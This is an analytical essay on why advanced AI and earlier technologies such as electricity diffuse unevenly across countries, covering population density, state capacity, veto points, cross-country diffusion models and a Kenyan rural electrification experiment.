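# How geography and state capacity shape the uneven diffusion of advanced AI

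## What it means for a technology to diffuse

The United States leads the world in building artificial intelligence models, yet a larger share of people use them in twenty other economies. In the second quarter of 2026, about 33 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, compared with 64 per cent in Singapore. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported these Microsoft figures in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft (2026) had already concluded from the second half of 2025 that leading in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself bring wide use.

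Economists use "diffusion" to mean the spread of a technology among users after its invention. Some countries adopt a major technology within a few years and use it heavily, while others wait decades or use it little. Three common explanations are how a country's population is distributed, how well its state can carry out decisions, and how many actors can block them. All three seem plausible for AI, but they are hard to test without clear definitions, because a country can be "behind" on a technology in several different ways.

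### General-purpose technologies and the rebuilt factory

Electricity and computing are among the few technologies that economists call general-purpose, meaning that most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its standard form in the 1990s. The further inventions matter most. Much of the value of a better electric motor comes only after someone designs new machines around it, and that person usually works in another industry and has to see the opportunity and pay to develop it.

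The term "general-purpose technology" is easily confused with "general-purpose AI", which *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for AI systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. "General-purpose AI" describes what a system can do, while calling AI a general-purpose technology makes a claim about the economy. A system could do many things well even if most firms didn't use it.

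The best-known account of why the benefits come late is *Computer and Dynamo*, by the economic historian Paul David. David compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric power, at a time when rapid innovation was producing disappointingly slow gains in measured productivity. The dynamo had once looked just as disappointing. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's retelling of David's argument. Around 1900, only 3 per cent of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work.

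Much of the delay came from the factories themselves. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how they worked before electricity. One steam engine or water wheel turned a long metal shaft, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shaft down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to it. More belts ran up through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. The shafts and belts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room.

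Factory owners first used electric motors to turn the same shafts that steam engines had turned. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, the motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced. One of them drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts, and nothing else inside the mill had changed. Using motors this way saved money where cheap water power was some distance away, because a wire carries power across a valley better than a cable or belt does.

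Manufacturers next divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Later they gave every machine its own motor, which eliminated the shafts. This finally let them arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, and build on one storey instead of stacking floors around an engine. David argued that this meant a new building and a new way of organising the work, so an owner whose old mill still ran had good reason to wait. Devine found older plants still driving line shafts with motors in the 1960s.

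By 1929 electric motors supplied about 78 per cent of the power driving American factory machinery. The productivity figures that Devine reproduces are consistent with a late payoff. Output per hour worked in manufacturing rose by 87 per cent in the forty years to 1919, and then by 72 per cent in the following ten. Output per unit of capital halved over the earlier period and rose by about half in the later one. The timing is suggestive, and Devine also draws on testimony from engineers and factory owners who lived through the change. Neither kind of evidence separates the effect of electricity from that of other changes in American industry in the 1920s, so I consider the size of the effect unsettled, though the mechanism is well described.

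### Arrival and intensity

Economists measure a technology's diffusion in two ways. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Intensity of use is how much the country uses the technology once it is there, relative to the size of its economy or population. American factories began using electric motors in about 1883, so the adoption lag was short, but the motors did very little of the factories' work for two decades. A country can also adopt a technology late and then use it heavily. Late adoption and low use need different remedies, because lifting an import ban shortens the lag but may not increase intensity.

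Arrival dates distinguish countries less for AI than they did for electricity, because a company can open a chatbot to much of the world in a day. Unless the company or a government bars the service, the lag is short almost everywhere, and the differences are in use. The opening comparison relies on the AI use share, which Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft estimates it from usage data that its own products collect, then adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. The share is a coarse measure of intensity, since a person who asked one question in three months counts the same as a programmer who has AI agents running all day.

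### Density

The argument from population density, the number of people per unit of area, is that networks cost more per person where people live further apart. A wire, pipe or railway costs roughly the same per kilometre however many people live beside it. If a kilometre of power line costs 10,000 dollars, fifty households along it would each have to pay 200 dollars, while two households would each have to pay 5,000.

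The cost of connecting each user depends on the number of users per kilometre of line, and a country's average population density can be a poor guide to that number. Most of Egypt is desert, but nearly all Egyptians live close together along the Nile and in its delta, so a line there passes many more homes than the national average would suggest. Two districts with the same area and population can also need very different lengths of wire if one has a single town and the other has scattered farms.

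Density lowers some costs but can make infrastructure harder to build. A new railway through a crowded district needs land from more owners and disturbs more neighbours, some of whom may be able to stop it.

### State capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, by taxing, administering, enforcing and hiring competent staff. Much of the thinking behind the term goes back to the sociologist Michael Mann, who in the 1980s distinguished two ways a state can be strong. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without negotiating with anyone in society. Infrastructural power is the ability to carry out decisions throughout society and across the whole territory. An emperor might have been able to execute any subject but had no means of learning what a distant farmer earned. The leaders of a modern democracy must bargain over a tax, but once they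 have passed it, it is deducted from wages before workers are paid.

*The Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009) turned a similar idea into an economic model with two kinds of capacity. Fiscal capacity consists of the institutions for raising taxes, such as a revenue service and a system for checking that people pay. Legal capacity consists of the courts, judges and property registers used to enforce contracts and private property.

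Each kind of state capacity limits what a government can choose. The government sets a tax rate *t*, but *t* cannot exceed a limit *τ*, because people can always earn a fraction 1 − *τ* of their returns in an informal sector that escapes tax. It also chooses how well to protect lenders, measured by the probability *p* that a lender gets the collateral when a borrower defaults, and *p* cannot exceed a limit *π*. Past investment sets both limits. A government can pay to raise them, but the increase takes effect only in the next period. Britain made this sort of investment in 1944, when it began collecting income tax directly from pay.

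The model also shows why capacity is hard to measure. A researcher can observe the tax rate a country has chosen but not the highest rate it could have enforced. Heavy taxation is good evidence of fiscal capacity, but light taxation may reflect either a weak revenue service or voters who prefer low taxes.

A state's capacity to protect property is also different from its restraint in not seizing it. Besley and Persson consider only protection against other private parties. They assume that the government won't seize property, and acknowledge that a fuller theory would have to include safeguards against it. A company deciding whether to build a power station cares both whether the courts will make its customers pay and whether the government will change the terms after the station is built.

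### Veto points

The need for other people's agreement might hold a government to its terms. A veto point is a stage at which some actor can stop or delay a decision. The political scientist Ellen Immergut developed the idea in work on health insurance in Sweden, France and Switzerland. She focused on the stages in each country's procedure where a lobby could block a law, rather than on the strength of the doctors' lobbies. In Switzerland, for instance, opponents who gather enough signatures can force a popular vote on a law that parliament has passed.

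George Tsebelis, another political scientist, focused on the actors who can block a policy change rather than the stage at which it can be blocked. His "veto players" are the individuals or groups whose agreement a country needs to change existing policy. They include institutions named in the constitution, such as a president or a second chamber, and the parties in a governing coalition. He argued that the difficulty of change depends on veto players' preferences as well as their number. If one disciplined party controls both chambers, the second chamber adds no obstacle, and two veto players who want opposite things make change much harder than five who broadly agree.

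Immergut and Tsebelis were writing about vetoes over laws and general policy. In debates about infrastructure, people often use "veto" to mean the power to stop a particular railway, pylon or data centre. The difference matters enough to need two terms: a policy veto is a veto point over changes in law or general policy, and a project veto is a veto point, such as a permit, a lawsuit or a local vote, over one construction project.

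Policy vetoes and project vetoes can push in opposite directions. Suppose a firm is considering a billion-dollar power line that will take thirty years to pay for itself. Its main fear is that a later government will cut the price it may charge once the line is built and cannot be moved. Policy vetoes make such a cut harder, and so may encourage the firm to build. But if every landowner along the route can go to court, project vetoes may delay the line for years or stop it altogether. A country can have many vetoes of one kind and few of the other, and a study that adds them into a single score could find no effect because the two effects cancel out. Policy vetoes also make bad laws harder to change.

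Delay alone does not prove that anyone has used a veto. A permit may take three years because an objector keeps appealing, or because the office has four staff and a thousand applications. The second delay comes from a shortage of state capacity, and abolishing the right of appeal would not shorten it.

### The three layers of AI

The spread of electricity use depended closely on building the network, because a village without a line had no power from the grid. With AI, by contrast, a student in Nairobi can use a model that runs on chips in another country, while the student's employer may not have changed its own work practices. AI therefore spreads in three layers: people using models, the data centres and power supply that run them, and organisations changing their work. A cause that matters a good deal for one layer may have little effect on another.

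To use a model, a person needs a device, electricity, an internet connection and enough skill to benefit from it. Population density matters mainly through its effect on the reach of electricity and internet networks. Where these already reach nearly everyone, most of the cost of connecting remote places has been paid. Where they do not, access to AI is uneven in the same way. State capacity could help through schools and subsidised connections, though a capable state can also block foreign services more effectively. Project vetoes should matter little here, since using a chatbot does not require planning permission.

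Data centres are buildings full of specialised chips, and they need land, grid connections and a lot of electricity. Permits, lawsuits and local votes affect them directly, as does the fear that rules will change, because the money is hard to recover once spent. The effect on people who live nearby is less clear, because users can be far away. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* cites the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Norway and Ireland as evidence that good access to technology, education and coordinated policy can bring rapid adoption even without frontier models or data centres. However, Singapore and Ireland host large data centres, so they are poor examples of adoption without them.

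The changes inside organisations most closely resemble those in David's factories. A hospital whose doctors use a chatbot only to draft letters is like a factory that attached an electric motor to its old shaft. To benefit more, it might have to change who sees which patient, who signs off a decision and how records move between departments. State capacity affects such changes, particularly where the organisation is part of the state, while density has no obvious bearing on them. Policy vetoes over changes to medical or employment law also matter, as do the vetoes of staff bodies with a right to approve new software, which theories of lawmaking leave out.

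High AI use and organisational change need not go together. Singapore ranks second in the world on AI use, but only 24 per cent of AI users there believe their leaders are clearly aligned on AI strategy, slightly below the global average of 26 per cent (Xinhua, *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users*, 2026, reporting a Microsoft survey). These figures reflect employees' views of their leaders, so they are only indirect evidence of whether firms have reorganised their work.

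## How fast and how deeply technologies have spread between countries

Economists took their standard picture of diffusion from American farmers planting hybrid corn. A few farmers tried the new seed early, most followed over several years, and the last came round slowly, so the share of corn land under hybrid seed traced an S over time. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted the S with the logistic formula:

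*Y* = *K* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

*Y* is the share of potential adopters who have adopted by time *t*, and *K* is the share who eventually will. The speed of adoption depends on *b*, while *a* moves the whole curve earlier or later. Adoption is fastest when *Y* reaches half of *K*.

The logistic formula suits hybrid corn better than electricity, because a field either has the seed or doesn't. A newly connected household may run a single light bulb, then add a refrigerator, heating and a car over the following decades, so electricity use keeps rising long after every home has a connection. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) examined about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that diffusion doesn't look logistic when the measure includes how intensively a technology is used. For a typical technology, adoption also varied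 about five times as much between countries as income per person did.

### A curve with two shifts

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn proposed a different curve in 2010. It has no ceiling, and in simplified form it is:

ln(use) = *h* + *gt* + *k* ln(*t* − *v* − *D*)

Here *v* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag, so *t* − *v* − *D* is the number of years a country has had the technology. Because of the logarithm, use rises steeply at first and then more slowly, while *gt* adds steady growth as the technology improves. A longer lag shifts the curve to the right. A lower *h* shifts it down, so the country uses the technology less at every stage.

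Suppose a technology reaches North in 1910 and South in 1930. Let *k* equal 1, so that use grows in proportion to the years since arrival, apart from a trend both countries share. Suppose South's *h* is low enough to halve its use at every date.

| Year | Years since arrival in North | Years since arrival in South | South's use relative to North's, with the delay alone | With the delay and the lower curve |
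|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 30 | 10 | 33% | 17% |
| 1970 | 60 | 40 | 67% | 33% |
| 2010 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 40% |
| 2110 | 200 | 180 | 90% | 45% |

The twenty-year delay leaves South's use two-thirds below its potential in 1940 but only a fifth below in 2010. The halving is permanent, so South's use approaches 50 per cent of North's but never exceeds it.

Researchers can also estimate the lag from the shape of the curve, without knowing when the first telephone reached a country. The curve bends sharply soon after a technology arrives and straightens over time. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) assumed that the curve bends in the same way everywhere, and estimated that bend mainly from the long records of the United States, Britain and France. They then looked for the lag and vertical shift that best fitted each of the other countries,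 after allowing for the fact that richer countries buy more of most things. When they let the bend vary, they could not reject the assumption of a common bend in 94 per cent of cases.

The method fails when records begin after the curve has flattened, because any lag then fits about equally well. Comin and Mestieri discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. The example leaves out that a late adopter's newest equipment is always some years behind the frontier, which permanently lowers its use. Comin and Mestieri removed this effect before calculating intensity.

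### Lags shrank while gaps in use widened

Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the mule spindle of 1779 to the internet. On average, a technology reached a country 42 years after its invention. The lag averaged 130 years for spindles and 6 for the internet.

Their main figure for intensity is that non-Western countries use a technology at 47 per cent of the Western level, with Japan counted among the seventeen "Western" countries. This probably understates the gap. The average seems to include the Western countries, whose gap is zero by construction, and leaving them out would lower the figure to about 36 per cent. The 47 per cent also refers to a parameter of their model, and a 1 per cent rise in that parameter raises output from the technology by about 4.6 per cent. Differences in actual use, measured in telephones or tonnes of steel, are therefore much larger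 than the differences in the parameter.

For each year later that a technology was invented, its adoption lag was about 1.1 per cent shorter in non-Western countries and 0.8 per cent shorter in Western ones, so arrival dates in the two groups drew closer together. But the gap in how intensively they used technologies widened. Non-Western countries' intensity of use relative to Western countries fell by 0.5 per cent per year of invention, which makes it about 40 per cent lower for a technology from 1950 than for one from 1850. Personal computers, for example, reached most countries within a few years of each other, whereas steamships arrived many decades apart, but the long-run gap in use is wider for computers.

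Adoption lags and intensity of use affect income. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the ratio grew by a factor of about 3.9. Comin and Mestieri applied their estimated trends in lags and intensity to a model economy in which the technological frontier starts advancing faster for everyone in 1765. The income ratio in the model grew by a factor of 2.95, or about 75 per cent of the actual increase. Lags and intensity contributed about equally in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, shorter lags worked to narrow the income gap, and if relative intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

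The 75 per cent figure depends on treating 25 technologies as typical of all technology, and on treating differences in use as a cause of differences in income. But poverty also reduces use, so if Comin and Mestieri allowed too little for that, some of what they call low intensity is just an effect of low income. When they assumed that income had a stronger effect on demand, intensity still diverged, by 0.44 per cent a year instead of 0.5. I find the divergence more convincing than the exact share of the income gap it explains.

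### How firm is the recent convergence?

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) updated these estimates in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, written for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks. They added electric vehicles, solar power, wind power and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, bringing the total to 31 technologies. The average lag was 41 years, and average intensity in developing economies was 53 per cent of the level in advanced economies, both close to the earlier averages. A regression in the same paper that separates the two groups of countries gives a relative intensity of 44 per cent.

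Fink and colleagues report that adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure is puzzling because the only post-2000 technologies in their sample, 3G and 4G, have average lags of 7 and 2 years. Lags have still become much shorter for digital technologies, but they remain long for some others, such as solar power (56 years) and electric vehicles (37 years). However, the study measures the electric vehicle lag from a 1973 General Motors prototype, and for much of that time hardly anyone anywhere could buy a modern electric car.

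More surprisingly, the paper finds that the gap in intensity has begun to close. Among technologies invented before 1990, relative intensity in developing economies fell by 0.29 per cent with each later year of invention. Among those invented from 1990 onwards, it rose by 1.2 per cent per year of invention, although another specification in the paper gives 0.45 per cent.

This evidence is thin. The later group consists only of 2G, 3G and 4G and contains 83 observations from developing economies. The year of invention explains about 5 per cent of the variation among those observations. The model produced usable estimates for only 98 of the 251 combinations of country and mobile technology.

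A bigger problem is that the data for these three technologies count the people a network covers, so someone who lives near a mast counts even if they have never owned a phone. Coverage also has a natural ceiling, so latecomers will tend to catch up once the leaders have covered nearly everyone. Measures closer to actual use show a wide gap. In the same paper, intensity in developing economies is about 43 per cent of the advanced level for mobile phones, 44 per cent for the internet and 50 per cent for personal computers.

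WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) says the gap in how intensively countries use technologies first widened and has now narrowed, but the estimates support only a weaker claim, that recent mobile networks reached poorer countries quickly and covered much of their populations. Even coverage has not converged for 5G, the newest generation. According to the same report, 12 per cent of Africans had access to it in 2023, against 74 per cent of Europeans. The report also notes that ChatGPT, which needed no new network, had users in virtually every country within days of its release.

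### What predicted adoption

Comin and Hobijn (2003), in *Cross-Country Technology Adoption*, looked for the causes of these differences in 23 industrial economies between 1788 and 2001. For each technology and five-year period, they compared each country's use with the cross-country average and tested which national characteristics were associated with above-average use.

Income mattered most consistently. A country that was 1 per cent richer was about 1 per cent ahead in adoption, and income alone explained 24 per cent of the variation. The population's education and skills also helped. Before 1970, a 3 per cent rise in secondary school enrolment went with roughly a 1 per cent rise in adoption, while for personal computers university education was the better predictor. Countries that traded more relative to the size of their economies were also slightly ahead.

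The type of government also made a difference. Countries adopted less if they were under military rule or if real executive power lay with someone who held no public office. Less intuitively, countries with effective legislatures also adopted less. Comin and Hobijn attribute this last result to lobbying by producers of older technologies. An effective legislature can veto policy, so the result is some evidence that such vetoes can slow adoption, but a single score for the whole legislature does not show which laws it blocked or who benefited.

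Experience with a technology's predecessor, which it replaces or builds on, usually helped countries adopt it. In transport and mass communication, countries that had used the predecessor heavily also used its successor heavily. In steel, however, countries that had invested heavily in an older process were slower to adopt the next one, much like the mill owners who kept using their line shafts.

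These patterns varied a good deal between technologies and periods. Schooling and trade mattered more after the Second World War, while the type of regime mattered more before it, partly because most of the 23 countries later became democracies. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that all 23 ended up rich, so the results may not hold for countries that stayed poor. The regressions include neither population density nor a direct measure of state capacity.

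Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether state capacity predicts how fast technologies spread in *Drivers of Technology Diffusion Speed in Countries*. They fitted logistic curves to 1,750 national records covering 112 technologies and measured speed by the steepness of each curve. Technologies spread faster in countries with higher state capacity, but state capacity explained only 2 per cent of the variation in speed, and the association disappeared once they accounted for the type of government. It returned in some models that also controlled for the technology's size or complexity. They conclude that state capacity is not a robust predictor of speed.

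The technology's own characteristics explained more. Small, cheap, simple and short-lived products spread faster than large and complex ones. Still, no combination of characteristics that Greene and colleagues tried explained more than 32 per cent of the variation. Fink and colleagues also found that differences between technologies explained more of the variation in adoption lags (about 58 per cent) than differences between countries did (about 28 per cent).

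State capacity could have little effect on how fast a technology spreads but a large effect on its final level of use, which Greene and colleagues did not study. The steepness of a logistic curve measures how quickly a country approaches its own ceiling, however low that ceiling is. If telephones reached one household in ten within five years and then stopped spreading, the country would count as a fast adopter. Comin and colleagues found that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next, which is a reason to look for lasting national causes of the final level.

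### Why poorer countries absorb less

*Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) offers a theory of how a country can stay behind indefinitely while growing as fast as the leaders. In the model, firms spend money to adopt techniques from the world frontier, and a country further behind has more left to copy, so each dollar spent on adoption yields more. If weak schools slow a country's adoption, it falls further behind, which makes copying easier, until its growth rate matches the frontier's. The gap then stops widening, but in the model it closes only if the country's own conditions improve.

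The country's long-run technology level, as a fraction of the frontier's, is:

*q* = [*θβπ* / (*Γ*(*ρ* + *g*))]^(1/*ε*)

The most important term is *θ*, absorptive capacity, the ability of a country's firms to take in and build on foreign knowledge. It depends on education, management and barriers to adoption. *β* is the probability that a firm keeps its profits rather than losing them to expropriation or corruption, *π* is the profit on each technique, and *Γ* is the cost of adopting. *ρ* measures how impatient people are, *g* is the frontier's growth rate, and *ε* measures how much being behind helps. If *ε* is 1, a country with half the absorptive capacity of an otherwise identical one will permanently have half its technology level, even though both grow at the same rate.

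Expensive credit also lowers *q*, because firms have to pay for adoption before they benefit. A poor match between the technology and local conditions lowers it too. Breeders develop seeds to resist the pests of the country where they work, and Acemoglu and colleagues reproduce evidence from 63 countries that new seeds were less likely to reach places with different pests. They warn that AI could similarly suit poorer economies badly if developers design it to save on whatever is scarce in rich ones.

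The theory explains a lasting gap better than a growing one. In the long run *q* is constant unless one of its terms changes, so the divergence that Comin and Mestieri found needs a further cause. Newer technologies might require more schooling, for instance, or fit poorer countries less well. The supporting evidence is also mostly correlational, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge. Countries with a stronger rule of law, more graduates and better management tend to have higher productivity and more technologically advanced exports, but high productivity also helps countries pay for courts and universities.

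Researchers also cannot tell from the size of a gap whether geography or the state caused it. In the formula, a scattered population would probably mean a higher *Γ*, a government that cannot protect profits a lower *β*, and one that cannot run schools a lower *θ*. All three reduce *q*. The vertical shift in the Comin–Hobijn curve has the same limitation because it combines every influence specific to a country and a technology, and Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use diverged. Two countries might both use a third as much electricity as a richer neighbour, one because its farms are too far apart to wire cheaply and the other because its utility cannot collect its bills. To distinguish these causes, a researcher would need to know what each connection cost and who could pay for it.

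## How population density sets the cost of an electricity connection

A power company that connects a village pays for two kinds of equipment. Each home needs its own meter and a cable from the nearest pole. The line of poles and wires is shared, so its cost per customer depends on how many of the homes along it sign up, as well as on how many it passes:

cost per connection = *e* + *L* / (*n* × *s*)

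Here *e* is the cost of the household equipment, *L* is the cost of a kilometre of line, *n* is the number of households per kilometre, and *s* is the share of those households that connect. The table uses illustrative costs of $300 for equipment and $20,000 per kilometre of line.

| Households per km | Share that connect | Connections per km | Line cost per connection | Total cost per connection |
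|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 40 | $500 | $800 |
| 50 | 30% | 15 | $1,333 | $1,633 |
| 5 | 80% | 4 | $5,000 | $5,300 |
| 5 | 30% | 1.5 | $13,333 | $13,633 |

Low take-up adds more to the cost of each connection where density is low. With 50 households per kilometre, a fall in take-up from 80 to 30 per cent adds $833 per connection. With 5 households per kilometre, the same fall adds $8,333. If a company charges the full cost, the high price can also deter households, which leaves fewer to share the line and pushes the price up further. *National electricity planning in Kenya*, a planning model from 2009, found that take-up often affected the cost per household more than the distance between homes did.

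### What Kenyan households would pay

Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, measured both the cost of connections and what households would pay for them. They worked with Kenya's Rural Electrification Authority in 150 communities in western Kenya. Each community consisted of the homes within 600 metres of a transformer, which steps power down to household voltage. The grid had already reached these communities, but about 95 per cent of households had no connection. The standard price of a connection was $398, and most rural Kenyans had an annual income below $1,000.

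In 2014 the researchers selected about 15 unconnected households per community, 2,289 in all, and randomly assigned each community to one of four prices. Households offered a subsidised price had eight weeks to accept.

| Price of a connection | Communities | Share of households that connected |
|---|---|---|
| $398 (no subsidy) | 75 | 1.3% |
| $284 | 25 | 7.1% |
| $171 | 25 | 23.7% |
| Free | 25 | about 95% |

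Almost everyone accepted a free connection, but few would pay even half the usual price. Kenya's energy ministry had predicted much higher demand.

Because the price affected how many homes contractors connected in each community, the experiment also revealed how cost changed with take-up. The average connection cost $1,226. For a community with *M* new connections, the researchers estimated:

average cost = 2,453/*M* + 999 − 3.2*M*

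A single connection would cost about $3,450, and ten would cost about $1,210 each. If all roughly 85 households in an average community connected, each connection would cost $739. The last figure is based on engineers' designs for 15 communities, because the experiment never connected a whole community.

Costs fell less than in the simple formula. Going from 17 connections to 85 cuts the average cost by about a third, whereas sharing one fixed line among five times as many homes would cut the line cost per home by 80 per cent. This is probably because a company doesn't have to run wires to homes that haven't signed up. The cost of a transformer is closer to a shared fixed cost. The median transformer cost $21,820, which Lee and colleagues left out because the transformers were already in place. It would add about $257 to each connection if 85 homes shared it, and $1,091 if 20 did.

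The researchers estimated from the demand at each price that households valued a connection at $147 on average, so connecting everyone would cost $593 more per household than the connection was worth to them. Later surveys, about 16 and 32 months after connection, also suggested that the benefits were small. Newly connected homes used only about 11 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with 190 in Nairobi, and the researchers found no meaningful gains in wealth, health or children's test scores. They calculated that a connection would be worth at least $1,857 at Nairobi's level of use, well above its cost.

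Lee and colleagues give several reasons why demand may have been unusually low. Many households may have wanted a connection but been unable to borrow the money in time. Of those asked about a hypothetical offer at $171, 58 per cent said they would accept, but only 27 per cent would if they had to pay within six weeks. Service was also poor. Households waited an average of 188 days for power after completing their paperwork, and 19 per cent of the transformers had at least one long blackout, lasting four months on average. Costs may also have been too high, since contractors put up 21 per cent fewer poles than the budgets included.

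If all these problems disappeared and incomes grew by 3 per cent a year for 30 years, the researchers estimate that connecting everyone would bring a net gain of $83 per household. Benefits that take longer than 32 months to appear could raise that figure. The study area was fairly densely populated, so the poor return came more from low incomes and a badly performing electricity system than from sparse settlement.

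### Homes per kilometre of line

The *n* in the formula is households per kilometre of line, not per square kilometre. If homes are spread evenly, the distance between neighbours varies with the inverse square root of density, so a district with a quarter of the density needs about twice as much line per home. Clustering can matter more than density. *The impact of geography on energy infrastructure costs* (Zvoleff, Kocaman and colleagues, 2009) used satellite images to map every roof at four rural African sites, then calculated the shortest network that would join them.

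| Site | Buildings per km² | Metres of line per building |
|---|---|---|
| Ruhiira, Uganda | 64 | 57 |
| Tiby, Mali | 25 | 33 |
| Potou, Senegal | 19 | 54 |
| Mbola, Tanzania | 12 | 100 |

Ruhiira is two and a half times as densely populated as Tiby but needs 74 per cent more line per building. Tiby's people live in a few compact villages, while Ruhiira's homes are scattered across steep country. These line lengths cover only the local network, and a village far from the grid also needs a line to reach it.

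Places with similar population density can have very different connection costs. *A scalable framework to measure the impact of spatial heterogeneity on electrification* (Fobi, Kocaman and colleagues, 2021) models hypothetical networks for 9.2 million buildings in Kenya. Two wards, the country's smallest administrative units, each had about 120 people per square kilometre, but their connection costs differed by $1,341. Among wards of similar density, 47 per cent differed by more than 20 per cent in the wire needed per building. Grouping homes into villages reduces the low-voltage wire needed between transformers and homes, and having villages close together reduces the medium-voltage wire needed between transformers.

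Terrain also affects the cost of a connection. In the Kenyan experiment, connecting everyone would cost $839 per household in the steeper communities and $657 in the flatter ones, while average costs were similar in communities with larger and smaller populations.

National averages hide even more variation in density, as Egypt's does. Spain has 94 people per square kilometre, not far below France and Portugal, according to its central bank, Banco de España. But about 87 per cent of Spain's square kilometres are uninhabited, so a local power network can mostly avoid them.

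Emery, Le Bihan and Halloy (2026), in *Connecting Electrical Grid Length and Material Stock to Population Density*, estimated how much difference a country's size makes. Using reported figures for 35 countries where everyone has electricity, they found that:

medium-voltage line = 0.17 × households^0.59 × area^0.36

The 0.36 is an elasticity, meaning that 1 per cent more land goes with 0.36 per cent more line. For the same number of households, a country ten times as large needs only about 2.3 times as much medium-voltage line. Sparse countries therefore pay more per household, but the increase is much smaller than the difference in average density. The sample contains only countries that finished electrifying, so it cannot show how often sparse settlement prevented others from doing so.

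### Sparse countries with electricity and dense ones without

Australia, Canada and Iceland have about four people per square kilometre, and practically everyone in them has electricity. Their people are heavily clustered, which makes them easier to connect than American farms were. The United States had about 17 people per square kilometre in 1940, shortly after it began its mass rural electrification programme. Lee and colleagues note that the programme took two decades to reach 90 per cent of households.

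Some far denser countries got electricity much later. The access rates below come from *Access to Electricity* (2026) by ESMAP, a World Bank energy programme. The 2010 rates are calculated from the report's average annual gains, and the densities are approximate.

| Country | People per km² in 2024 | Access to electricity in 2010 | Access to electricity in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 1,200 | 55% | over 99% |
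| Rwanda | 540 | 10% | 72% |
| Burundi | 500 | 5% | 20% |
| Malawi | 180 | 9% | 16% |
| Chad | 16 | 6% | 13% |

Bangladesh is one of the most densely populated countries in the world, but in 2010 nearly half its people had no electricity. Burundi is about thirty times as densely populated as Chad, but the share of its people with electricity is only 7 percentage points higher. Rwanda and Burundi are hilly neighbours with similar densities, yet their access rates now differ by 52 points, so something other than density must explain most of that gap.

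Income is one possible explanation, since about three-quarters of the countries with universal access achieved it only after reaching upper-middle or high income, according to ESMAP. Richer households are more likely to sign up, which raises *s*, and they use enough power to help pay for the line. In the parts of Burundi, Liberia and Rwanda that the grid had already reached, only 31 to 38 per cent of households were connected, because of connection fees and the cost of wiring a home. Take-up that low makes even a dense district expensive to serve. Governments can also pay for connections that customers cannot afford, as the United States and Rwanda did on a large scale.

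ESMAP found that most countries that achieved universal access to electricity before 1990 did so by extending the grid as their economies grew, and that this worked well in denser countries. A sparse country can do the same, but it needs richer customers or larger subsidies.

### Solar home systems and mini-grids

The World Bank (2026) counts 655 million people without electricity, more than 560 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Up to 85 per cent of the region's unserved people live in remote villages far from the grid, according to *Multiobjective optimization-based design and dispatch of islanded, hybrid microgrids* (2026). The power line is the main expense in connecting them, and two newer technologies reduce or remove that expense.

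A solar home system consists of a panel, a battery and a few lights or small appliances. It needs no line, so the cost per connection is *e*, however far apart the homes are. Sparse settlement affects only the cost of delivery and repairs, and the price of the equipment doesn't rise if a neighbour decides not to buy.

A mini-grid is a small power plant with its own local network. It replaces the long line with a plant that the village shares:

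cost per connection = *e* + (*P* + *wL*) / (*H* × *s*)

*P* is the cost of the plant, *w* is the length of wire within the village in kilometres, and *H* is the number of homes. Suppose a village is 20 kilometres from the grid and 80 of its 100 homes connect. At $20,000 per kilometre, the line to the village would cost $5,000 per connection. A $100,000 solar plant would cost $1,250 per connection, and the village needs the same internal wiring either way. If the village were 2 kilometres from the grid, the line would cost $500 per connection, and the grid would be cheaper to build. Mini-grids therefore suit compact, remote villages. *Partitioning Distribution Networks for Integrated Electrification Planning* (2024) also reaches this conclusion. Mini-grids help scattered farms less because *w* is large, and their cost per connection still rises if few homes connect.

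The comparison also depends on how much electricity people get. ESMAP counts a household as having access if it has at least 3 watts for four hours a day, enough for basic lighting. Most solar home systems provide this or the next level up, which can run a television. A good mini-grid can supply at least 800 watts for 16 hours a day.

Between 2015 and 2023, off-grid solar brought electricity to more than 30 per cent of Uganda's population, 20 per cent of Kenya's and over 10 per cent of Rwanda's, so part of Rwanda's lead over Burundi in electricity access may not come from the grid. Worldwide totals are much less certain. ESMAP estimates that off-grid solar served 449 million people in 2024, while the International Renewable Energy Agency counts only 31 million. ESMAP's figure includes products from many more sellers, as well as systems that people with a grid connection bought as backup.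 ESMAP's mini-grid estimate of 48 million people relies on data from 2022.

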